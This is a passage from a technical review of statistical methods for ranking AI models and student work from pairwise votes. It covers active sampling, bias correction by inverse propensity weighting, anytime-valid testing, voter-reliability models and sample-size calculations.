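This is a much larger saving than the 5% from Chatbot Arena's rule, probably mainly because proximity sampling actually concentrates on close pairs. The range of scores also matters. The best model would beat the worst 99.7% of the time if they were 1,000 points apart, and random sampling wastes many votes on such lopsided battles. If all the models were within 150 points of each other, proximity sampling would exclude no pairs, and its only remaining benefit would be more even vote counts. A leaderboard that regularly retires weak models already gets some of this saving.

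Wang and colleagues also found evidence for proximity sampling in real votes. When they resampled the votes, ratings from the proximity-sampled data varied substantially less than ratings from uniformly sampled data. They still needed random sampling at the start, because for about two weeks the site had only around ten models and no reliable scores to show which were close.

### Narrowing one model's interval

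Leaderboard operators sometimes want a more precise score for one model, such as a new release that many people are asking about. Oyarhoseini and colleagues adapted their framework to choose battles for this purpose. They use an influence function, which quickly approximates the effect of adding or removing a vote, to predict how much each possible extra battle would shrink the model's confidence interval. They add the battle with the largest predicted reduction, refit the scores and repeat.

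One measure of a model's uncertainty is the reciprocal of its total Fisher information, the sum of p(1-p) over all its battles, where p is its predicted chance of winning. Because p(1-p) is largest when p is 1/2, the most useful opponent is generally the one closest in strength. The measure doesn't account for how well the opponent's own score is known, so it can overvalue a battle between two new models.

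The influence-based method was tested on seven datasets, including ones on basketball, tennis and AI models. For each dataset, the tests used a target from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking and added 12 battles. The method shrank the interval more on average than one modelled on Chatbot Arena's rule, and both shrank it far more than random pairs did. All the reductions were below 1%.

The small effect is expected. The average model in the Chatbot Arena data had about 1,800 votes, so 12 more is an increase of 0.7%, which shrinks an interval by about 0.3% whichever similar opponents the site chooses. Random sampling would include the target model in less than one of the 12 battles on average, so most of the advantage over random pairs comes from showing the target model, and much less from the choice of opponent. The outcomes in this test were also artificial, because the researchers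 always gave the win to the model with the higher estimated score.

Targeted sampling seems to help more when models have very different numbers of votes. In the same Chatbot Arena data, Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose 25 extra battles to reduce the uncertainty of the whole leaderboard. These added only 0.04% more votes but cut the sum of the models' uncertainties by about 1%, presumably because they involved the models with the fewest informative battles.

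## Bias from active sampling and how estimates correct for it

If the statistical model behind the ranking doesn't describe people's preferences correctly, the sampling policy can change the ranking itself, and more votes do not help. The previous sections mostly treated the choice of pairs as a matter of efficiency, where a poor choice wastes votes but the ranking still comes out right with enough of them. This holds only if the model is correct.

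### How the policy can change the winner

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. No item is better overall, because each wins 60% of its votes against one opponent and 40% against the other. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this cycle of preferences, so its fitted scores depend on which pairs people compared. The table shows the scores that the fit would approach with unlimited votes.

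| Share of votes on A-B, B-C and C-A | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.41 | 0 | -0.41 | A |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | -0.41 | 0.41 | 0 | B |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.22 | 0 | -0.22 | A |

In the second row, the model adds A's lead over B to B's lead over C and predicts that A would beat C in 69% of votes. A would actually lose 60% of them, but nobody voted on that pair. In the last row, a tenth of the votes are between A and C, and C wins most of them, which reduces A's lead by half but does not remove it.

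Collecting more votes makes the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it. With 10,000 votes split as in the last row, the usual 95% interval for A's lead over C runs from about 0.36 to 0.50, and the interval for A's lead over B also excludes zero. A researcher would conclude that A is the best item, although sampling the pairs equally would show a three-way tie.

If A really did beat C 69% of the time, the model would be correct and every row of the table would give the same scores. The policy would affect only their precision. With 10,000 votes, the 95% interval for A's lead over C would be ±0.06 with equal sampling, ±0.07 with the 45-45-10 split and ±0.08 with no votes on C against A. In large samples, the scores would also be the same if the policy depended on earlier votes, because the probability of choosing each pair multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve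 the scores, which leaves its peak in the same place.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Inverse propensity weighting removes the policy's influence by giving each vote a weight of one over the probability that its pair was shown. If π is that probability, the fit chooses the scores s that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{votes}} \frac{1}{\pi}\,\log P(\text{vote} \mid s)$$

Here is the calculation for 10,000 votes split 45-45-10, assuming that the results match the true preferences exactly.

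| Pair | Probability | Votes | Weight | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B | 45% | 2,700 to 1,800 | 2.2 | 6,000 to 4,000 |
| B-C | 45% | 2,700 to 1,800 | 2.2 | 6,000 to 4,000 |
| C-A | 10% | 600 to 400 | 10 | 6,000 to 4,000 |

All three pairs now count equally, and each item has 10,000 weighted wins and 10,000 weighted losses. The fit gives a tie, as it would with equal sampling.

Chiang and colleagues use these weights for Chatbot Arena's scores. In an active design the probabilities change with every vote, so a site has to record each pair's probability when it chooses the pair. It cannot reliably reconstruct these probabilities later from the vote counts.

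Counting every pair equally is one possible choice of weights. It gives a pair of weak models as much influence as the top two, so a model can take first place partly by beating weak models by a wide margin. Like average win rates, the weighted scores depend on which items take part. If someone adds an exact copy of C to the example, B takes first place because it now has two opponents that it usually beats. Weighting keeps the mix of opponents the same when the sampling policy changes, but it cannot determine which mix is right.

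### Rare pairs and the minimum chance of being shown

Weighting cannot correct for a pair that voters never see, because there are no votes to weight. Many of the methods described earlier have this problem. For example, a method that always shows the pair with the highest expected information gain gives every other pair a probability of 0. The usual remedy is to choose some pairs at random, often 10% of them, so that every pair has a minimum chance of appearing.

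If that minimum is very low, the weights become very uneven. Suppose a site ranks ten models. In 90% of battles it compares two of the top five, and in the rest it picks at random from all 45 pairs. Each of the ten pairs within the top five then has a 9.2% chance of appearing, and each of the other 35 has a 0.22% chance, so their votes get weights of about 11 and 450 respectively. Out of 10,000 votes, only about 780 would be on the 35 rare pairs, but they would carry 78% of the total weight. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of equally weighted votes by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives about 1,300.

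The problem gets worse with more models. If a site with 50 models chooses pairs at random in 10% of battles, a rare pair may appear only once in about 12,000 battles, and a single vote on it would then have a weight of about 12,000.

If a site gradually reduces random sampling as the ranking becomes clearer, a pair's probability of being chosen may shrink towards zero. Sargent and colleagues prove that no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can then improve at the usual rate, where 100 times as many votes cut the error to a tenth. For example, if the probability falls as one over the square root of the number of votes so far, a pair gets about 200 of the first 10,000 votes and 2,000 of the first million, so its error falls only to about a third. The confidence intervals of Chiang and colleagues likewise require every pair's probability to stay above some fixed minimum and eventually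 settle at a steady value.

The minimum also makes users judge more answers from weak models, which the site has to pay for. Predictions from AI judges can reduce the variance and allow a lower minimum, as a later section explains.

### Sandwich standard errors

Standard errors must account for the weights. In the three-item example, the weights on the 10,000 votes add up to 30,000. Ordinary software that treated this total as the number of real votes would give the gap between A and C a standard error of 0.016. The correct standard error is about 0.044, because most of the information about that gap comes from the 1,000 votes on C against A. Equal sampling would give 0.028, so the uneven design needs about 2.5 times as many votes for the same precision.

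The sandwich formula gives the correct figure. Let H be the curvature of the weighted log-likelihood and V the variance of the votes' weighted contributions to its slope, estimated from the votes themselves. The covariance matrix of the scores is then

$$H^{-1}\,V\,H^{-1}$$

The sandwich formula gets its name because V sits between two copies of the same matrix. If the model is right and all the weights are 1, V equals H and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. If the model is wrong, the sandwich formula still gives valid standard errors in large samples. Chiang and colleagues compared it with a bootstrap in simulations and chose the sandwich formula because its intervals were smaller in large samples.

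### A test of four policies

The danger is easy to see with circular preferences, but how much it matters for real AI models is less obvious. Sargent and colleagues tested this in their simulated arena of ten models, taking the Bradley-Terry fit to all possible comparisons as the truth. Each of the 1,000 trials had 10,000 simulated votes, about 27.5% of them ties, to match the rate on Arena.

They tried four sampling policies, each of which chose a pair at random 10% of the time. For each policy, they calculated 90% confidence intervals for all 45 score differences, with and without weighting. The table gives the worst coverage among the 45 differences.

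| Policy | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: only the current top five | 40% | 88% |
| Favour pairs with close scores | 50% | 87% |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| A rule like Arena's in 2025: favour the top 30% | 72% | 88% |

The weighted intervals seem to work as intended under every policy. Even if all 45 intervals had exactly 90% coverage, the lowest result in 1,000 trials would be around 88% by chance.

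The unweighted intervals did well only under the 2024 rule, which samples almost uniformly. The 2025-style rule gives each of the top three models three times the usual weight, so two of them are paired about seven times as often as two models outside the top three. This skew is not extreme, but under it the worst interval missed the true difference in 28% of trials instead of 10%.

More votes would probably make these failures worse. If a fixed bias explains the 40% coverage, quadrupling the votes would reduce coverage to about 2%, because the interval would be half as wide around the same wrong value. The test does not show how often the bias would change a model's rank, since a small bias can make a narrow interval miss the true value without changing the ranking. The reward model's preferences may also depart from the Bradley-Terry model more or less than human voters' preferences do.

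Active sampling still helps after estimates are corrected for the sampling policy. In the certification test described earlier, all the scores were weighted, and targeting models that might still be the best raised the share of successful trials from 38% to 52%. With 200 trials per policy, this gain of 14 percentage points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so its size is quite uncertain.

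That policy suits weighted scores well because it compares each remaining contender with all the other models, whereas the greedy policy mostly compares the top five with each other. When all pairs count equally, a contender's score depends on its results against every other model, and a policy that rarely compares it with weaker models measures some of those results poorly.

### Stopping when the result looks good

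Weighting corrects for how a site chose the pairs, but not for how it decided when to stop collecting votes. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong if the researcher calculates it once, after a number of votes fixed in advance. A researcher who checks after every batch and stops as soon as one item is clearly ahead has many chances to be misled. If two images are equally good, checking at the 5% level after each equal batch gives a false winner about 14% of the time with five batches and about 19% with ten.

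The problem grows with the number of items. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate AI models answering the same test questions and checked the ranking 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the method. The intervals of Sargent and colleagues also assume a stopping point fixed in advance. A site could therefore weight its votes correctly and still announce false winners if it decided when to stop by looking at the results.

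Anytime-valid methods keep their guarantee however often someone looks and whatever the reason for stopping. They are easiest to understand as a betting game. Suppose we want to show that A beats B more than half the time:

1. Start with one unit of imaginary money.
2. Before each vote, bet 20% of the money on A at even odds.
3. If A wins, multiply the money by 1.2. If B wins, multiply it by 0.8.
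4. Declare A better if the money ever reaches 20 units.

If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the money cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. This bound holds for the whole experiment, so the researcher can check the amount after every vote. Statisticians call the amount of money an e-process.

If A wins 60% of votes, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 150 votes. A conventional test with a fixed sample size needs about as many votes to have an 80% chance of detecting this lead. But a 20% bet is the best size for a 60% win rate. If A won only 55% of votes, bets of that size would be too large and the money would not tend to grow. Since nobody knows the win rate in advance, Khosravi and Huo divide the starting money among five bet sizes, from 3% to 50%, and use the average.

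*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes to arena battles. Its method, SERPANT, tests each pair of models and limits the chance of even one false claim about the ranking. It chooses battles with a tournament that uses past results, and it can also identify the top k models.

According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT divides the permitted error equally among all the ordered pairs. Ten models make 90 ordered pairs, so in the betting game each test would have to reach 1,800 units instead of 20. Money grows exponentially when the bets are good, so for a 60% win rate, the number of votes needed on a pair would rise only from about 150 to about 370.

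Testing each pair on its own votes also avoids the bias in the three-item example, because the results of A against B do not affect the test of A against C. However, if SERPANT certifies A over B and B over C, it also certifies A over C, which would be wrong if preferences were circular.

Khosravi and Huo's method uses the logical links between pairs to extract more information from the same evidence, but it requires every model to answer the same questions, so it can't rank models from arena votes.

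### Uniform sampling as a baseline

Combining anytime-valid methods with active sampling can reduce efficiency. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied the related problem of estimating one model's accuracy on a set of test questions without asking all of them. Their active rules used earlier models' results to predict which questions would be most informative. In simulations with 500 questions, no rule was best in every setting, and uniform sampling was competitive with the active rules and sometimes better.

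Part of the reason is again that an answer to a rarely chosen question gets a large weight, so one result can move the estimate a long way. In the betting game, a large enough move in the wrong direction would take the money below zero, so the method has to make smaller bets. If one question is a tenth as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling, the largest safe bet on an accuracy above 50% shrinks by a factor of seven. The money then grows more slowly, and the interval takes longer to narrow. Hsu and Shekhar also tested a construction based on likelihood ratios, which was less sensitive to rare questions but more affected by wrong predictions.

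This finding concerns test questions rather than pairs of models, and it probably applies only partly to ranking. With test questions, the goal is to estimate an average over all of them, so every question matters equally. In a ranking, many pairs have obvious results, and a site that wants to find the best model needs only rough measurements of most of the others. The certification test suggests that targeting can still help in that case. But very small sampling probabilities cause problems in both settings, and any active method should have to beat uniform sampling.

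### Inflated reliability in school assessment

Active sampling can also mislead when the model is exactly right, if each item has only a few votes. The best-documented case is adaptive comparative judgement, the method that Alastair Pollitt promoted for assessing students' work. Judges compare two pieces of work at a time, and software selects pairs with similar scores. It then reports a coefficient called scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in the scores reflects real differences in quality:

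$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared standard error}}{\text{variance of the estimated scores}}$$

The reported reliabilities were very high. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial in which 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 design portfolios, covering less than 6% of the possible pairs. The standard deviation of the scores was about 4.5 times the typical standard error, which gives a reliability of 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays.

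In 2015 Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, showed that such figures can be misleading. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, report simulations in which adaptive pairing gave reliabilities above 0.8 from random data. If judges vote at random, there are no real differences to measure, so the coefficient should be near zero. A value of 0.8 means the variance of the scores is five times what the standard errors can explain.

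Suppose, for example, that four essays are equally good and judges choose winners by tossing a coin. A beats B and C beats D. A Swiss tournament then pairs the two winners, A and C, and the two losers, B and D, so one essay must finish with two wins and another with two losses. If the researcher had fixed these four pairs in advance, there would be a one in eight chance that every essay finished with one win and one loss. Adaptive pairing rules out this tie, so the scores spread out more, but the standard errors do not account for this. In later rounds, lucky essays mostly meet other lucky essays, and few comparisons link the top of the list with the bottom to correct the early luck.

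Every pair here is truly 50-50, so the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. The error comes from having too few votes on each essay, which inverse propensity weighting does not fix.

The same inflation appeared with real judges. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, ran an adaptive and a non-adaptive study of English essays. They also had judges compare every pair in a subset of the essays, which showed how much adaptive pairing had inflated the spread of scores. In the final published figures, correction lowered the adaptive study's reliability from 0.97 to 0.84, so the share of variation due to error was about five times as large as the study had reported. The non-adaptive study's reliability was 0.72. The conference version gives 0.82 for the corrected adaptive study and 0.70 for the non-adaptive one.

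The benefit of adaptive pairing is doubtful here. The corrected adaptive figure is still higher than the non-adaptive one, which suggests some benefit. But the non-adaptive scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one, and a more precise scale should normally agree better with outside marks.

An inflated reliability coefficient can also lead to worse decisions. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* notes that people use these coefficients to decide how many comparisons an assessment needs and to compare scheduling methods. An adaptive method can therefore seem to need fewer comparisons only because its coefficient is inflated. The usual way to reduce bias in the scores is to add a penalty that shrinks extreme values, but current penalties don't account for the extra bias from adaptive schedules.

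### The developers' reply

The developers of the adaptive software accepted the criticism. Kimbell, whose project at Goldsmiths, University of London, produced the method, describes their investigation. In one study, two separate teams judged the same essays. Each team's reliability was about 0.95, so their scores should have correlated at about 0.95, but the correlation was only 0.64. Some of the difference may come from the teams valuing different things. In two mathematics studies, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87 with reliabilities of around 0.9, so the inflation of reliability is not always large.

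In 2018, Rangel-Smith and Lynch simulated the judging of 100 pieces of work under various conditions. The reliability coefficient was most inflated in the first ten rounds and with inconsistent judges. They recommended that the software keep a minimum gap between the estimated scores of paired pieces instead of choosing the closest pairs. With a gap of 1.5, each piece should go through at least 15 rounds before anyone trusts the coefficient, and with a gap of 2.5, at least 12. The original software had aimed for a gap of 0.67. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 and 15 rounds seemed sensible, but asked whether adaptivity was worth the trouble, since random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more judging. Kimbell replied that the degree of adaptivity can be adjusted.

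Fisher information gives a rough answer to Bramley's question. A vote on a pair with a gap of 0.67 provides 0.22 units of information, and one with a gap of 1.5 provides 0.15. Bramley considers a standard deviation of 1.9 realistic for the true scores. With that spread, a vote on a random pair provides about 0.125 units on average, so the safer adaptive rule, with its gap of 1.5, gains only about 20% over random pairing. A rule with a gap of 2.5 does worse than random pairing. Rangel-Smith and Lynch also simulated expert judges, for whom the standard deviation is 6.6. Most random pairs are then too easy to be informative, and a gap of 1.5 provides about three and a half times as much information per vote as random pairing.

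## Differences between prompts and between people

An essay or image is the same for everyone who judges it, but an AI model writes a new answer to every prompt. A vote between two models is therefore one person's verdict on one pair of answers to one prompt. A single score for each model averages over a mix of prompts and people, and a different mix can produce a different ranking.

### One score for many kinds of prompt

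Suppose model A wins 80% of votes against model B on code and 30% on poetry. If half the prompts are about code and half are about poetry, A wins 55% overall and ranks first.

| Share of code prompts | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 40% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 70% |

B takes the lead when code makes up less than 40% of the prompts. On an arena, the mix depends on what users type, and the 55% figure would be a poor guide for someone who mostly wants poems.

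How often one model beats another can depend heavily on the topic of the prompts. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, using an AI judge and 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but 53% on film recommendations. Thirty prompts are too few to show that GPT-4 was better at recommending films, but the difference between the two topics is much too large to be due to chance.

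*UNICBE* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's score depends on the prompt and on the opponent. It used 20 models, 805 prompts and an AI judge, and scaled the scores to average 1. On average, scores from a single prompt differed from the scores based on all prompts and opponents by more than 0.25, and scores from a single opponent differed by about 0.05. Part of the gap between these two figures is noise, because a single-prompt score uses only 19 comparisons and a single-opponent score uses 805.

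### Agreement between voters

People also disagree about the same two answers. Chiang and colleagues asked two experts, both graduate students, to judge 160 past battles from each of two pairings, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama 2 13B and GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts did not know which model was which, and spent three to five minutes on each battle checking facts. The last column of the table shows the agreement expected by chance, given how often each voter chose GPT-4-Turbo and ignoring ties.

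| Opponent | Voters | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 73% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79% | 76% |

The crowd agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, which Chiang and colleagues describe as high. This is good evidence that the crowd could tell which model was better overall, but much weaker evidence that its individual votes were right. GPT-4-Turbo was much better than both opponents, and voters who nearly always choose the same model will agree most of the time anyway.

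According to Chiang and colleagues, the experts disagreed mostly on prompts that have no correct answer, while the crowd's additional disagreements arose mostly because people overlooked factual errors. A ranking method should ideally treat these two kinds of disagreement differently, because an overlooked error is noise, while two people who want different things from a poem can prefer different responses without either being wrong.

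### Estimating each voter's reliability

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) shows that 10% of poor-quality votes can be enough to corrupt the rankings on an open leaderboard. Votes decided by coin toss and spread evenly over all pairs do the least harm. If they make up 10% of the votes, a 60% win rate becomes 59% and the true order stays the same. Votes that deliberately favour one model, or careless votes concentrated on a few pairs, can change the order.

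Crowd-BT, one of the active methods in the earlier tests, tries to solve this by estimating each voter's reliability along with the scores. It comes from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. Each voter k has a reliability $\eta_k$, the probability of agreeing with the true preference. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that i beats j, then

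$$P(k \text{ votes for } i) = \eta_k\,p + (1-\eta_k)(1-p)$$

A voter with a reliability of 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. At 0.5, the voter chooses at random, so the votes don't affect the fit. At 0, the voter is consistently wrong, and the fit counts each vote as a vote for the other item. In between, a vote on two evenly matched items carries $(2\eta_k-1)^2$ times the usual Fisher information, where $\eta_k$ is the voter's reliability. This is 64% for a reliability of 0.9 and 16% for 0.7, so about six votes from a voter with a reliability of 0.7 carry as much information as one from a perfect voter.

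The fit alternates between the two unknowns:

1. Assume that every voter is perfectly reliable and fit the scores.
2. Keep those scores fixed and find the reliabilities that best explain the votes.
3. Keep the reliabilities fixed and refit the scores.
4. Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes.

The starting point matters because the model fits the votes equally well if we reverse the sign of every score and replace every reliability r with 1 − r. We therefore cannot tell from the votes alone whether most voters are right or wrong. Starting from perfect reliability assumes that most are right. When many voters may be bad, Chen, Bennett and colleagues recommend starting from each voter's results on a few questions with known answers.

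The active version chooses the voter as well as the pair. It uses some votes to test voters on pairs whose order is already clear, and others to resolve uncertain ones. On real data, it reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the full labelling cost.

An arena can't do this easily, because it doesn't choose its visitors and most of them vote only a few times. Chatbot Arena had fewer than three votes per user in January 2024. Suppose the better model wins 70% of the time on a typical pair. A voter with a reliability of 0.9 would choose the better model 66% of the time, and telling that voter from someone clicking at random would take about 60 votes.

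### When disagreement looks like carelessness

A more serious problem is that Crowd-BT assumes one true order. Suppose 70% of voters like short answers and choose A, the more concise model, 90% of the time. The other 30% like detail and choose B 90% of the time. A wins 66% of all votes. Crowd-BT can fit these votes perfectly by giving the first group a reliability of 1 and the second a reliability of 0. It then counts the second group's votes for B as evidence for A, and estimates A's chance of winning at 90%.

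Chen, Jiao and Lin use the same kind of reliability in their method for maximising Kendall's coefficient, described earlier. They describe poorly informed or malicious workers whose answers oppose "the majority (truth)". Treating the majority's answer as the truth is reasonable for questions like which city is further away, but not for questions of taste.

Chatbot Arena's test for suspicious users has a similar weakness. It flags people whose votes are unusual compared with earlier votes on the same pairs, so it cannot distinguish careless voters from those with unusual taste. Chiang and colleagues tried it on 25 normal users and 25 bad users who had typed nonsense, or "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the 25 bad users and one normal user.

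Crowd-BT can also ignore useful votes. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) points out that it gives systematically biased voters reliabilities near 0.5, as if they voted at random, so their votes contribute nothing to the ranking. Yet someone who usually clicks on the left may still choose the right-hand answer when it is much better. The FactorBT model is meant to recover this information by estimating how much each voter depends on irrelevant features such as position.

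A newer method by Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, multiplies the score gap by the voter's competence, β, which runs from -1 to 1:

$$P(k \text{ votes for } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_k(s_i-s_j)}}$$

The two models describe different kinds of mistake. At a gap of 6, a Crowd-BT voter with a reliability of 0.9 still chooses the worse item 10% of the time, like someone who sometimes clicks without looking. A voter with β = 0.5 has trouble seeing small differences but rarely misses large ones, so this voter chooses the worse item 18% of the time at a gap of 3 and only 5% of the time at a gap of 6.

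Shejole and colleagues report that their method did better than existing ones on real and synthetic data, especially when there were many spammers, and that it needed no questions with known answers. Like Crowd-BT, however, it assumes one true order and would reverse the votes of people who like detailed answers.

### Repeated votes

Asking someone to compare the same pair twice can help to distinguish carelessness from unusual taste. Someone who clicks at random will often contradict themselves, while someone with unusual taste will usually make the same choice again. Swapping the positions of the two answers the second time would also expose people who always click on the left.

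Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, give another reason to repeat comparisons. They want to rank models by average utility, which depends on how strongly people prefer one model to another as well as how many prefer it. Ranking by win rate can give a different order. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by a score gap of 1 and the other 30% prefer B by a gap of 3. A wins 53% of votes, but the average gap is 0.2 in favour of B.

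This cannot be detected from one vote per person. If everyone had the same slight preference for A, with a gap of 0.10, A would also win 53% of votes, so the two populations would be indistinguishable however many people took part. If each person voted twice on the same models and task, the two answers would match 70% of the time in the mixed population and 50% of the time in the uniform one.

Two votes reveal that people differ, but it takes more to find the average gap. The obvious estimate of one person's gap is the logarithm of the model's wins divided by its losses, but this is infinite if one model wins every time. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods uses

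$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}$$

where W is the number of wins in d repeated votes and $H_0$ is zero. Averaged over many people, its error shrinks exponentially as d grows. In the mixed population, this estimate still favours A with seven votes per person and first favours B with eight.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows as the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models. Making Δ ten times smaller therefore adds only a fixed number of repeats, whereas a more naive method, which averages maximum likelihood estimates capped at the largest possible gap, can need 100 times as many. They also give a randomised method that occasionally needs many repeats but uses a constant number on average, however small Δ is.

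These results depend on every voter's answers having the same, known amount of noise. The method treats consistent answers as a sign of strong preference, but a careful person with a mild preference also answers consistently. Shejole and colleagues assume the opposite, that everyone has the same preferences and only their care varies. In both models, a vote depends on the voter's care multiplied by the strength of their preference, so the two can't be estimated separately from votes alone.

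Repeated votes would also be hard to collect. Users rarely judge the same two models on the same task more than once, and people who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it. One vote per person is enough to estimate a win rate, so a site that only measures which model wins more often doesn't need repeated votes.

### Choosing prompts on which models differ

If researchers control the prompts, they can choose those as well as the models. Good models often give equally good answers to an ordinary prompt, and a vote on such answers contributes little to the ranking. The Maximum Discrepancy competition, described by Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, looks for prompts on which two models' answers differ most:

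1. Have every model answer every prompt in a large pool.
2. For each pair of models, measure how similar in meaning their two answers to each prompt are.
3. Choose the prompts with the least similar answers, while avoiding prompts that resemble ones already chosen.
4. Ask people which answer is better, allowing ties, and calculate Elo scores.

Researchers first used the idea to compare models of image quality, and *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applies it to reward models.

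People cast all the votes. In an April 2024 version of the paper, 13 postgraduate volunteers compared eight models on four skills, with 30,000 prompts in the pool for each skill. The method picked ten prompts per pair of models, or 280 comparisons per skill. The overall ranking had the same top five models as Chatbot Arena's, in the same order. In a test of mathematical reasoning with seven models, the method's ranking differed from a ranking by accuracy on a standard set of school problems only in the last two places. Choosing ten prompts per pair at random instead put the second-best model fifth.

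But choosing prompts this way exaggerates the differences between models. In the mathematics test, the best and worst models were 355 Elo points apart with selected prompts and only 81 with random ones. The first gap implies that the best model would beat the worst 89% of the time, and the second 61%.

Choosing prompts that separate two models should increase the measured gap between them. Suppose models A and B are equally good on 90% of prompts, and A wins 80% of the time on the rest. On random prompts, A wins 53% of votes, a lead of 21 Elo points. If the method selects only the prompts that separate the models, A wins 80%, a lead of 241 points.

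The order of A and B can also change. If B wins 55% of the time on the other 90% of prompts, B is slightly better overall, but A is still far ahead on the selected prompts. Weighting the votes, as in the previous section, cannot correct this because most prompts had no chance of being selected.

The way the method selects prompts can also change what the test measures. For writing, it mostly selected open-ended prompts such as short stories, and people preferred longer, more detailed answers. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 455 words and came first, while ChatGLM3-6B averaged 221 and came last. The Maximum Discrepancy competition therefore seems better for finding models' weaknesses or ranking them roughly than for estimating how much better one model is than another in ordinary use.

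### Spreading votes evenly

UniCBE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, instead tries to cover models and prompts evenly. This helps because random sampling can include too many prompts of one kind. In the code and poetry example, 1,000 votes on random prompts give A's overall win rate a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. With exactly 500 votes on each topic, the error falls to 1.4 points, so an even split needs about a quarter fewer votes to match the precision of random sampling.

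UniCBE gives every combination of two models and a prompt a weight, which is the product of three parts:

- The first part favours pairs of models that voters have rarely compared, and prompts on which those models have rarely appeared.
- The second favours pairs whose win rate is still uncertain.
- The third favours models with few comparisons so far, which are usually new ones.

It then shows the combination with the highest weight. Removing the first part reduced accuracy the most.

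In the main test, Yuan and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 models at random and compared them on all 805 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. UniCBE needed over 17% fewer votes than random sampling to reach the same accuracy, and over 50% fewer when a new model joined after every 2,000 votes. Neither result used human votes, but Yuan and colleagues also replayed human votes on six models from a benchmark called MT-Bench. UniCBE again did better than the alternatives, though there were few votes and the results fluctuated more.

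The savings also depend on having a fixed set of prompts, which an arena lacks because its users write their own.

### How many votes are enough

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many votes a test needs to detect that one model is better. If the better model wins a share 1/2 + δ of the votes, ignoring ties, a test at the 5% significance level has a 90% chance of detecting the difference after about

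$$n = \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

votes. This is about four times as many as in the earlier table of small gaps, where the majority only had to favour the right item.

| Win rate of the better model | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 29 |
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 55% | 1,050 |
| 52% | 6,600 |

In the code and poetry example, it takes about 1,050 votes to detect that A wins 55% of the time overall. Separate tests would need only 29 votes to show that A is better at code and 66 to show that B is better at poetry, and most people would find those results more useful.

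Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 votes each, not counting ties. The typical pair needed only 26 votes. But in six pairs the better model won at most 60% of votes, and the median pair among these needed about 500. Close pairs made up 14% of comparisons in a dataset of image preferences and 41% in a dataset of code preferences. When a test finds no significant difference between such models, it is often just because there were too few votes.

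Lee recommends first estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In the paper's example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, which gives a target of 731 votes. But the 95% interval for the win rate runs from 42% to 70%, so the number needed could be as low as 66 or far higher than 731, and the other model might be better. A researcher would do better to decide the smallest difference worth detecting and plan for enough votes to detect it.

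Lee also proves that if the difference between two models is spread over many kinds of prompt, no way of dividing the votes does much better than following the natural mix of prompts. If it comes from only a few kinds, it helps to try every kind briefly and then concentrate on those with the largest differences. This tests whether the models differ on any kind of prompt, so estimating which is better overall would still require weighting the results by how common each kind is.

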